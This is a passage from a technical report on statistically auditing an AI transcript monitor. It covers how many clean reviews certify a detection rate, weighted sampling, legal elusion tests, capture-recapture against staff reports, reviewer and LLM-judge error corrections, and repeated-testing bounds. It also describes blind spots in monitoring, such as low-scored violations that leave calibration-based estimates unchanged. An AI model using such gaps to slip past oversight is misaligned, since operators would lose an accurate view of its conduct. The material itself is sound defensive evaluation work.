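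The table shows how the provable rate grows with the size of the audit. The last column is the probability that the audit finds nothing if there are 20 misses.

| Clean reviews | Misses still possible | Provable detection rate | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,980 | 2.6% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 298 | 21% | 82% |
| 37,300 | 80 | 50% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 73% | 12% |

Certifying a detection rate of 50% takes about 37,300 reviews, none of which finds a miss. At five minutes each, that is about 3,100 hours of reading, and more than half of these audits would fail because reviewers would find at least one of the 20 misses. If the operator decides beforehand to allow reviewers to find up to two misses, the audit requires about 78,300 reviews and passes about 79% of the time.

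Spreading the reviews over a year makes the work more manageable. With 80 confirmed detections and about 3,100 clean reviews a month, the operator could certify an average detection rate of 50% for the year. But the average might not show a month of poor detection, and the operator would have to wait a year for the result.

### Reviewing the likeliest transcripts

Random audits ignore the monitor's scores, even though a missed violation may have scored just below the threshold. Suppose 16 of the 20 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts. Reading 1,000 of those at random would find 1.6 misses on average, compared with 0.02 from reading 1,000 drawn at random from all unflagged transcripts.

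To estimate the total from such a sample, the operator has to correct for the uneven selection. Inverse-probability weighting does this by counting each violation found as 1 divided by its transcript's probability of being reviewed. The resulting sum is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,000 high-scoring transcripts and 1,000 of the other 984,920. A violation from the high-scoring group then counts as 10 and one from the low-scoring group as about 985. If reviewers find two violations, both in the high-scoring group, the operator estimates 20 misses and a detection rate of 80%.

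Every unflagged transcript must have some chance of being selected for review. An operator who audits only the high-scoring group would estimate 16 misses on average, and reviewing more transcripts from that group would not reveal the other four.

With 1,000 reviews in each group, the estimated number of misses has a standard deviation of 64, compared with 100 for 2,000 reviews chosen at random. About 96% of the remaining variance comes from the four misses in the low-scoring group. Reviewers usually find none of them, but in about one audit in 250 they find one, which raises the estimate by 985.

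#### How to divide the reviews

Neyman allocation minimises this variance by making the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. For a yes-or-no label with violation rate p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In the example, the high-scoring group gets a weight of 10,000 × 0.040, or 400, and the low-scoring group gets 984,920 × 0.0020, or about 1,985. Of 2,000 reviews, 335 therefore go to the high-scoring group and 1,665 to the low-scoring group, which lowers the estimate's standard deviation from 64 to 53. A high-scoring transcript is still about 20 times as likely to be reviewed as a low-scoring one.

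Neyman allocation is best for estimating the total but not for finding misses. Reviewers would find at least one miss in only 42% of audits, compared with 82% if they split the reviews equally. An operator who wants examples for improving the monitor should put more reviews into the high-scoring group than Neyman allocation does.

Neyman allocation also requires the violation rate in each group, which the operator doesn't know. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation* (2024) recommends forming the groups from predictions of where the model is likely to be wrong. Importance sampling gives each transcript, rather than each group, its own selection probability. The best selection probability for estimating the number of misses is proportional to the square root of the transcript's predicted probability of a violation. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance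 Sampling* (2026) combines grouping with importance sampling to monitor deployed classifiers with few labels.

The predictions may be poor. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019), which discusses how to measure the share of bad videos on a platform, notes that classifier scores often reflect the training data instead of live traffic. Poor scores don't bias the weighted estimate, because the weights depend only on selection probabilities that the operator set. But they can make it very imprecise if the sample includes a violation that had little chance of being selected. Setting a minimum selection probability limits this imprecision. With a minimum of one in 1,000, each violation in the sample counts as at most 1,000 violations.

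Missing verdicts are harder to deal with, because when reviewers skip some of the selected transcripts, the probability of getting a verdict is no longer the one the operator set. Unofficial Google Data Science recommends post-stratification, which groups the completed reviews by score and weights each group by its known share of traffic. This removes the bias if, among transcripts with similar scores, violations are as likely as harmless transcripts to be missing a verdict. That assumption could easily fail if reviewers give up on long, confusing transcripts.

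#### Dividing reviews between flagged and unflagged transcripts

If reviewers can't read every flag, the operator must also decide how many flagged transcripts to sample. In *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023) studied this choice for email classifiers at Yahoo. Reviewing more flagged items always improves the estimate of precision. The best ratio of flagged to unflagged reviews for estimating the detection rate is √(Ω₀/Ω₁), where Ω₁ is the odds that a flagged item is a true case and Ω₀ is the same odds for an unflagged item.

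One of Shang and colleagues' classifiers flagged about 3% of emails, with a precision of 86% and a detection rate of 56%. Estimating both rates to within five percentage points took 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails, so a flagged email was about 1.85 times as likely to be in the sample. Shang and colleagues found that sampling flagged emails somewhat beyond the best ratio does little harm to the estimate of the detection rate, and they generally recommend oversampling because it greatly improves the estimate of precision.

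In the running example, Ω₁ is 80 to 5,000 and Ω₀ is 20 to 994,900, so the best ratio is reviewing about 3.5 flagged transcripts for every 100 unflagged ones. Of 6,000 reviews, about 205 would go to flagged transcripts. An operator who reads all 5,080 flagged transcripts to catch as many violations as possible has only 920 reviews left for unflagged transcripts to estimate what the monitor missed.

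The formula relies on a normal approximation, which needs at least five or ten cases in each cell of the table. The other 5,795 reviews would yield 0.12 misses on average, and finding five misses would take about 249,000 reviews. The formula therefore suits deployments where violations are much more common, and here it is only a rough guide to dividing the work.

### Coverage audits

Targeted sampling improves the estimate but can weaken the guarantee. For grouped samples, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari split the allowance for error between the groups, calculate an exact upper bound for each group, and add the bounds. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 transcripts in each of the two score groups and find two violations in the high-scoring one. With 97.5% confidence for each group, there are at most about 72 misses in the high-scoring group and 3,630 in the low-scoring one, so the provable detection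 rate is 2.1%. A random audit of 2,000 unflagged transcripts that found no violations would give 5.1%, because about twice as many reviews would fall in the low-scoring group.

Choosing transcripts more cleverly cannot avoid this difficulty. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider audits meant to show that N unflagged items contain fewer than *m* misses. If an audit reaches this conclusion wrongly with probability at most δ, wherever the misses lie, and reaches it with probability at least 1 − β when there are no misses, it must review at least (1 − β − δ) × N/*m* unflagged items on average. This holds even if the audit chooses each item based on earlier results and reads every flagged item.

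The proof compares a deployment with no misses to one with *m* randomly placed misses. The two look the same unless the auditor opens one of those *m* transcripts. Each review has an *m*/*N* chance of finding a miss, so the auditor needs on the order of *N*/*m* reviews to tell the deployments apart.

To certify 50% in the running example, the operator has to rule out 81 or more misses. If δ and β are both 5%, any valid audit needs at least about 11,000 reviews on average. The simple clean audit takes about 36,100, slightly fewer than the 37,300 above because this calculation allows for sampling without replacement. A better method could therefore reduce the number of reviews by a factor of about three at most. To do better than that, the operator has to assume something about where the misses are, for example that low-scoring transcripts contain almost none.

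The paper works out exact bounds for several ways of sampling.

| What reviewers read | What the operator can certify |
|---|---|
| A random sample of unflagged items | A maximum number of misses |
| A random sample of unflagged items and all flagged items | A maximum number of misses and a minimum detection rate |
| Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged items | A minimum detection rate |
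| A random sample of all items | A maximum share of items that are misses |
| A random sample of all true cases | A minimum detection rate |
| Samples of unflagged items at several thresholds | A maximum share of misses at every threshold |

In the paper's worked example, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 of the excluded sentences and find none relevant, so the filter missed at most 853. They also read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, so the filter found at least 4,983. With 95% confidence, its detection rate is at least 4,983 ÷ (4,983 + 853), or 85.3%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would reduce this lower bound to 79.5%, and two would reduce it to 74.9%. The 800 reviews are enough for this bound because about 5% or more of the sentences are relevant, whereas violations in the running example are around 500 times rarer.

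An operator can also use an audit to choose the monitor's threshold. Lowering the threshold adds flags without removing any, so the number of misses cannot rise. If the operator sets a list of thresholds and a maximum number of misses beforehand, they can test the lowest threshold first and work upwards until one fails. Each test can use the full 5% allowance for error, and the chance that the last threshold to pass allows more misses than the maximum is still at most 5%.

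Developers who retrain the monitor on misses found in an audit need a fresh sample to certify the new version, just as they would with other test data. The main results assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have long audited the documents that their software rejects. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for documents relevant to the case. Keyword searches or classifiers select some for lawyers to read, and lawyers call the rejected documents the null set. In an elusion test, they take a random sample of the null set and calculate the share that is relevant, known as the elusion rate.

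A low elusion rate does not by itself show that a search was good, though it is often presented as proof. Grossman and Cormack (2020) write in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that "by itself, elusion conveys no useful information". If 1% of documents are relevant, a search that finds nothing has an elusion rate of only 1%. The monitor in the running example has an elusion rate of 0.002%, but a monitor that flagged nothing would also have a low rate, 0.01%.

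Grossman and Cormack propose a protocol that estimates the detection rate instead. An expert reads 400 documents that the search marked relevant, 400 that human reviewers marked irrelevant, 1,600 that the classifier excluded and, if the lawyers used keywords, another 1,600 that the keywords excluded. The expert reads them in random order without knowing which group each came from. The lawyers then scale up the number of relevant documents found in each sample to the full size of its group, as in the Begg-Greenes correction. According to the protocol, 1,600 documents are enough to determine whether more than 0.23% of an excluded group is relevant. In the running example, 0.23% of the unflagged transcripts would be about 2,300 misses, so a sample of that size would be of little use.

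A patent case between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how a court dealt with a low elusion rate. *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, written by the court-appointed special master, Favro, in July 2023, describes the test. Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the full null set of 662,502 documents would contain about 530 missed documents. O2COOL then asked for one more keyword search, which returned 28 documents, all of them relevant and none of them in the sample.

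Favro thought this result raised questions about the reliability of the elusion test, but it is weak evidence of a problem. A random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 90% of the time, and 28 is far below the estimate of 530. The exact 95% interval for that estimate runs from about 70 to 2,000, so the sample gives only a rough idea of the number of misses. Favro also ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search, which had found only 18 new documents. This was sensible because targeted searches can find misses with little effort, although they don't show how many remain.

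Grossman and Cormack also recommend targeted searches when relevant documents are rare and reviewers can guess what the missed ones look like. An operator could similarly search unflagged transcripts for a known trick. To include the results in a weighted estimate, the operator would have to treat them as a separate group and count the violations in that group separately from those in the random sample.

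### Comparing two detection channels

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If 80% of the second group are marked, the first catch probably included about 80% of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, works for monitoring if some violations are also discovered without the monitor, for example through reports from staff or customers. OpenAI has compared its monitoring with employee reports in this way.

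Suppose people report 10 of the month's violations, and the monitor flagged 8 of them.

| | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 72 |
| Not flagged | 2 | Unknown |

If reporting is independent of flagging, the ratio of flagged to unflagged violations should be the same in both columns. The unknown number is then 72 × 2/8, or 18, for a total of 100 violations and a detection rate of 80%.

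The reported violations also give a confidence bound, because they serve as a random sample of all violations. If the monitor caught all ten, the exact 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. This is a stronger bound than 37,300 clean reviews of unflagged transcripts would give, because every report concerns an actual violation and reviewers don't have to search through harmless transcripts.

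The method depends on people being as likely to report a violation that the monitor missed as one that it flagged. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly require the known cases used in an audit to be a random sample of all true cases. They point out that cases found by reviewing flagged items don't meet this condition.

The assumption fails if people and monitors notice the same easy cases. Suppose that 60 of the 100 violations are blatant and 40 are subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones, so its detection rate is 80%. People report 18 of the blatant violations and two of the subtle ones, and the monitor flagged one of those two. The monitor therefore caught 19 of the 20 reported violations, so the operator estimates that it has a detection rate of 95% and missed about four violations, when it actually missed 20.

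The odds of detection among reported violations equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the reporting rate for detected violations to the reporting rate for missed ones. The table applies this to a monitor with a true detection rate of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1.

| How likely people are to report flagged violations, compared with missed ones | Apparent detection rate |
|---|---|
| Five times as likely | 95% |
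| Twice as likely | 89% |
| Equally likely | 80% |
| Half as likely | 67% |
| A quarter as likely | 50% |

Violations that are easy for both people and the monitor to catch make the monitor look better than it is. The bias goes the other way if people mostly notice violations the monitor can't detect, such as damage that becomes apparent only after the task has ended. Collecting more reports doesn't correct either error. If the monitor flagged 190 of 200 reported violations, the lower confidence bound on its detection rate would be about 92%, well above the true rate of 80%.

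The monitor can also create dependence. If staff learn of a violation from one of its alerts and then file a report, the case will wrongly count as an independent confirmation. The operator should record how each person found the violation and exclude any report that began with an alert. A channel that relies on different evidence, such as customer complaints, is also better than a second AI model that reads the same transcripts, because that model may miss the same subtle cases.

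Grossman and Cormack compare two reviews of the same documents without the independence assumption. They sample all four cells of the table, including the documents that neither review selected. In the running example, that cell would contain nearly all the traffic, so sampling it would be as inefficient as any other random audit.

An operator can instead calculate how far dependence between flagging and reporting would lower the bound. If the monitor caught all ten reported violations, the lower bound on its detection rate is 74%, or odds of 2.86 to 1. If people might be up to five times as likely to report flagged violations as missed ones, the operator divides those odds by five, which lowers the bound to 36%. The factor of five needs justification, but 36% is still far above the 2.6% lower bound from 1,000 clean random reviews.

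## When reviewers and automated judges make mistakes

The audits described so far treat a reviewer's verdict as correct. But reviewers clear some violations by mistake and report some harmless transcripts as violations. Both errors change the rates an operator calculates for the monitor.

### How reviewers' errors distort the monitor's rates

Suppose a test set has 1,000 violations and 9,000 harmless transcripts. The monitor flags 800 of the violations and 45 of the harmless transcripts, so its true detection rate is 80% and its true false-alarm rate is 0.5%. The operator doesn't know which transcripts are violations and relies on reviewers, who recognise 700 of the violations and never mistake a harmless transcript for one. The measured rates then depend on how many of the 300 violations missed by the reviewers were also missed by the monitor.

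| Violations that reviewers miss | Measured detection rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None of those the monitor misses | 71% | 3.7% |
| A random 30% of all violations | 80% | 3.1% |
| All of those the monitor misses, and 100 others | 100% | 1.6% |

The estimated false-alarm rate is too high in every row because reviewers mistakenly clear some transcripts that the monitor flagged correctly, and those flags are counted as false alarms. Shared errors make the monitor look better on both measures. In the last row, the operator would conclude that the monitor catches everything.

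Reviewers and monitors may make the same errors because some violations are hard to spot, or because reviewers read the monitor's explanation before deciding. Hiding the explanation removes only the second cause.

Audits of unflagged transcripts are also weaker when reviewers miss violations. In the running example, reviewers read 37,300 unflagged transcripts and found no violations, which certified a detection rate of at least 50%. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the violations they read, the unflagged transcripts could contain up to 114 violations instead of 80, and the certified rate falls to 41%.

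When violations are rare, wrongly reported ones distort the measured detection rate more than missed ones do. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000,000 transcripts in the running example, recognise 70 of the 100 violations and wrongly report 1% of the harmless transcripts, about 10,000. The monitor flagged about 56 of the recognised violations and 50 of the wrongly reported transcripts, so its measured detection rate is 106 out of 10,069, or about 1%. The operator can reduce this error by having a second person check the roughly 10,000 reported transcripts. Finding the violations that reviewers missed would mean rereading the other 990,000.

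### People miss more when targets are rare

A reviewer's detection rate can depend on how often violations appear. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested this in breast cancer screening. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, which kept the share of cancers near 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer.

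The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Each of the 15 cancers missed in normal work was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the later session, and seven were found by all six. The false-alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the later session, though that difference could be due to chance. The two settings also differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists knew that the later session was a study.

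Laboratory experiments also find that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports more misses and fewer false alarms at 2% prevalence than at 50%, and attributes much of the effect to a shift in people's decision criterion, which is like raising a monitor's threshold. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and attributes misses at low prevalence primarily to wandering attention.

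These experiments used images, so the effect may differ in size for transcripts. But the conditions for it exist in the running example, where one flagged transcript in 64 contains a violation, compared with one unflagged transcript in about 50,000. If reviewers read every transcript and recognised 88% of the violations among flagged transcripts and 70% among unflagged ones, they would estimate the monitor's detection rate at 83% instead of the true 80%. If they recognised only 40% among unflagged transcripts, the estimate would be 90%.

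Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. At 10% prevalence, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. A majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. If three independent reviewers each recognise 40% of violations, a majority recognises only 35%. Escalating a transcript when any one of the three flags it would catch 78%, but it would also raise more false alarms.

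Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to label, and users received feedback on other images with known answers. Users missed fewer cancerous cells when these made up half of the feedback images instead of 20%, but they raised more false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. With feedback at 20% prevalence, groups of nine missed 28% of cancerous cells when they gave yes-or-no answers. When users gave probabilities, which the researchers recalibrated using the images with known answers, groups missed about 9% and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

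Another remedy is to insert known targets into the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that inserting such targets and giving feedback helped people detect rare letters on a screen without noticeably increasing false alarms. The benefit depended on how often the inserted targets matched the real ones. Inserting test cases into an audit might therefore help reviewers stay alert mainly to violations that resemble those cases.

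### Correcting a count for known error rates

An operator who knows a monitor's error rates can estimate how many violations occurred without reading any transcripts. The flagged share is the denominator of the earlier formula for precision:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Solving for prevalence gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

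prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The numerator subtracts the flags that would occur if every transcript were harmless. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags violations and harmless transcripts equally often. The same formula works for a human reviewer or a language model used as a judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula requires a judge that does better than chance.

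In the running example, the monitor flags 5,080 of 1,000,000 transcripts. Subtracting the 5,000 expected false alarms leaves 80, and dividing by 0.795 gives about 100 violations. This estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate, which is 50 times the prevalence. If the operator assumes a rate of 0.49% instead of 0.5%, the estimate rises to 226 violations, and at 0.51% it falls to −25.

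A confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance for the estimated prevalence θ:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here p is the flagged share of n transcripts. The operator has measured the specificity q₀ on m₀ harmless transcripts and the sensitivity q₁ on m₁ violations. The table applies the formula to the running example with 10,000 harmless test transcripts and 50 test violations.

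| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation of the estimated number of violations |
|---|---|
| Chance variation in the month's flags | 89 |
| Measurement of the false-alarm rate | 887 |
| Measurement of the detection rate | 7 |

The combined 95% interval is about 100 ± 1,750 violations. Reducing the uncertainty from the false-alarm rate to 25 violations would take 12.6 million test transcripts known to be harmless, which is more than a year of traffic. Even if the detection and false-alarm rates were known exactly, the interval would be about 100 ± 175. An operator should report the interval, because an estimate of zero or below doesn't show that there were no violations.

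The correction is more useful when violations are common. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 200 human-labelled cases, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. For most prevalences, intervals based on raw judgements almost never contained it.

Small calibration sets leave a judge's error rates uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. The judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The exact 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.7% to 9%, so if it called 5% of new pairs similar, the true share could be between zero and about 5%. The paper accounts for this uncertainty with a bootstrap that redraws both error rates in each resample.

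The error rates must also apply to the cases being corrected and count the same units. *Catching One in Five* warns that its judge's recall of about 0.2 is the share of failure patterns caught, while its reported failure rate counts conversation turns. Combining the two therefore gives only a rough illustration.

Using one set of error rates to compare two AI systems is also risky. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. Dividing by a J of 0.09 turns a one-point error in the false-alarm rate into an error of about 11 points in the estimate. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before deciding whether to use the same error rates for both.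 An operator who replaces the monitored model but keeps the old error rates faces the same risk.

### Several fallible raters and no reference label

The Rogan-Gladen correction requires some cases with known answers. Latent-class methods are designed to estimate every rater's error rates from patterns of agreement alone. They treat the truth as a hidden variable and estimate the prevalence and error rates that best explain the raters' verdicts.

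Dawid and Skene described a widely used version in 1979. The analyst starts with a guess at each correct answer, often the majority vote, and uses those guesses to estimate each rater's error rates. The analyst then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Whether the data can determine the error rates depends partly on the number of unknowns. With two raters there are five: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. The raters' verdicts form a four-cell table with only three independent proportions, so many combinations of rates fit equally well. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second population can solve this. It adds three proportions but only one unknown, its own prevalence, for a total of six proportions and six unknowns. The raters must have the same error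 rates in both populations, and the prevalences must differ, because otherwise the second table would repeat the first.

With three raters, one population is enough. Their verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent proportions from which to estimate seven unknowns: the prevalence and each rater's detection and false-alarm rates. If raters err independently, the covariance between any two raters' verdicts is prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × J₁ × J₂, where J₁ and J₂ are their values of Youden's J. The rater whose verdicts covary most with those of both others is therefore the most accurate, as measured by J. The analyst must also assume that raters do better than chance, because otherwise swapping the meanings of "violation" and "harmless" fits the data just as well.

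Independence here means that, once the truth is known, one rater's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Suppose 500 of 1,000 transcripts contain violations. A monitor and an AI judge both miss the same 100 violations and flag the other 400, while a human independently recognises 350, including 70 that both AI systems missed. A latent-class model can fit these data perfectly with estimates of only 400 violations and no errors by either AI system. The human's 70 extra discoveries are then counted as false alarms.

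The assumption that errors are independent is harder to satisfy when violations are rare. If two monitors each had the rates of the running example and erred independently, both would flag about 64 violations and 25 harmless transcripts a month. If the second monitor instead flagged one in ten of the first's false alarms, both would flag 500 harmless transcripts. Legitimate security work could easily cause that much overlap. More complex models allow for dependence between errors, but they add unknowns, so estimating them requires more raters, more populations or some cases with reliable labels.

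### Combining automated judgements with human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes no assumption about how a judge's errors arise. A language model labels every transcript, and people label a random subset. The estimate is the model's average label over all transcripts plus the average human-minus-model difference in the subset. This difference corrects the model's bias, however large, if the human labels are right, but any errors that people share with the model remain.

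Suppose 20% of transcripts contain a minor violation. A judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% labels 100,000 transcripts and flags 26%. People label another 1,000 transcripts chosen at random and find violations in 200, while the judge flags 260 of the same 1,000. The human rate is 6 percentage points lower than the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 26% − 6% = 20%.

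Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

σ_f²/N + σ_ε²/n,

where σ_f² is the variance of the model's labels on N transcripts and σ_ε² is the variance of the human-minus-model difference on n. In the example, this is 0.1924/100,000 + 0.0964/1,000, a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give 1.26 points, so using the judge is worth about 630 extra human labels.

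The PPI++ refinement multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight keeps its variance no higher than with human labels alone. The best weight in the example is 0.66, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.87 points. By Chen, Guo and Li's rule of thumb, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and model labels, which is 53% here.

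PPI saves almost no human labels when violations are rare. The squared correlation is then approximately the detection rate times the precision. In the running example that is 0.8 × 0.016, or 1.3%, so 1,000 human labels with PPI give an estimate about as accurate as 1,013 without it. Without a weight, PPI would have about 50 times the variance of human labels alone. The best weight is about 0.016, which in effect counts each flag as 1.6% of a violation.

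Changing the estimator would not fix this design, because Chen, Guo and Li show that PPI++ with the best weight already reaches the lowest variance possible in large samples for yes-or-no labels. To do better, the operator has to improve the monitor, or sample transcripts more often when they are more likely to be positive and use inverse-probability weighting. A monitor with the same detection rate but 50% precision would save about 40% of the labels.

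For common outcomes, PPI++ usually gives much narrower intervals than Rogan-Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 414 to 494 human choices between pairs of chatbot answers, using a random tenth as labelled data. Across 1,000 random splits, PPI++'s 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan-Gladen's were nearly useless, averaging 76 to 96 points.

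The Rogan-Gladen correction can also give a less precise estimate than human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both for the correction to reduce the variance, even with unlimited automated labels. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on chatbot comparisons, although one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

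An important advantage of Rogan-Gladen over PPI is that the labelled cases can have a different prevalence from the traffic. If an operator applied PPI to the running example using a test set that was half violations, the average human-minus-model difference would be 9.75 percentage points. Adding that to the 0.5% of transcripts flagged would give a prevalence of about 10%, a thousand times too high. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen avoids this bias as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. PPI needs human labels on a fresh random sample of the traffic, so the monitoring software described in GLIDE's *Monitors* combines human and automated labels within each new batch.

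### Estimates without any labels

Some methods use only the monitor's scores, which must be calibrated, meaning that among transcripts scored 0.3, for example, 30% contain violations. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate precision and the detection rate from such scores. The scores of the flagged transcripts add up to the expected number of detected violations, and those of the unflagged transcripts add up to the expected number of misses. In the running example, calibrated scores would add up to about 80 for the flagged transcripts and 20 for the unflagged ones, which gives a detection rate of 80% without human review.

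Very small calibration errors can ruin this estimate. The 994,920 unflagged transcripts should have an average score of 0.00002. If the average is 0.00012, the expected number of misses rises to about 120 and the estimated detection rate falls to 40%. If the monitor rounds these scores to zero, the estimated detection rate is 100%. Reviewers would have to read about 25,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a violation to distinguish a violation rate of 0.00012 from one close to zero. Checking the calibration therefore requires much of the human work that the method was meant to avoid.

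Calibration can also fail when behaviour changes. In an earlier paper, *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) considered cases where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. They found that the error in estimated accuracy often rose in proportion to the calibration error. According to the 2025 paper, the relationship between inputs and correct answers typically changes in adversarial settings such as fraud detection.

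Suppose users find a trick that produces 50 more violations a month, all with scores near zero. The monitor's true detection rate falls from 80% to 53%, but the scores still add up to 80 and 20, so the estimate stays at 80%. Kivimäki and colleagues' method also gives a confidence interval, here about 72% to 88% at its widest. The interval allows for chance variation in which transcripts contain violations, but not for wrong scores. More transcripts would make it narrower but no closer to 53%.

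## Estimates that stay valid under repeated checking

The confidence bounds above are valid for one calculation, on a number of cases that the analyst fixed beforehand. But operators usually recompute a monitor's rates every day or week and act when a rate looks bad.

Suppose a monitor's true false-alarm rate is exactly 0.5%, the highest rate its operator will accept. Each day, an analyst tests that day's transcripts, with a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the monitor exceeds the limit. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. GLIDE makes the same argument against using an ordinary confidence interval to compare each new batch of data with a threshold.

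Pooling all the data since launch reduces the problem, because each day's total includes the earlier data and so successive tests usually agree. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the false-positive rate for repeated 5% tests on a trial's accumulating results when both treatments work equally well.

| Number of 5% tests | Chance of a wrong conclusion, separate data each time | Chance of a wrong conclusion, accumulating data |
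|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

The last column grows slowly, reaching 53% after 1,000 tests, but it tends to 100% as the number of tests increases without limit. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. As n grows, an average of n observations differs from the true value by up to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors. That is only 2.3 at a million observations, but it has no upper limit, so the difference eventually exceeds any fixed number of standard errors.

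Repeated checking without a rule was common in medicine too. In a survey that Pocock describes, researchers on 33 of 40 cancer trials had analysed the results while the trial was running. Of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no rule.

### Dividing the error allowance over time

A confidence sequence solves this problem with a stronger guarantee. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one sample size, while a 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing it at all sample sizes at once. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as moving "for all t" inside the probability statement. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that this guarantee is equivalent to a 95% chance of containing the true value whenever the analyst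 chooses to stop.

A simple version needs only two facts. The first is Hoeffding's inequality: the average of n independent observations between 0 and 1 differs from the true average by more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. The second is that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, the sum of 1/n² over all positive integers n, equals π²/6.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, combines them by giving the interval at sample size n an error allowance of

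δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²).

These allowances add up to δ. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the intervals' separate chances of being wrong, so it is at most δ however long the operator keeps checking. The half-width at size n is √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

With δ = 5% and 1,000 observations, the half-width is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single Hoeffding interval. Part of the extra width covers looks that never happen if the operator checks only after every 100 cases. That operator can divide δ among the actual looks, with 6δ/(π²k²) for the k-th. The half-width at 1,000 cases, the tenth look, is then 6.6 points.

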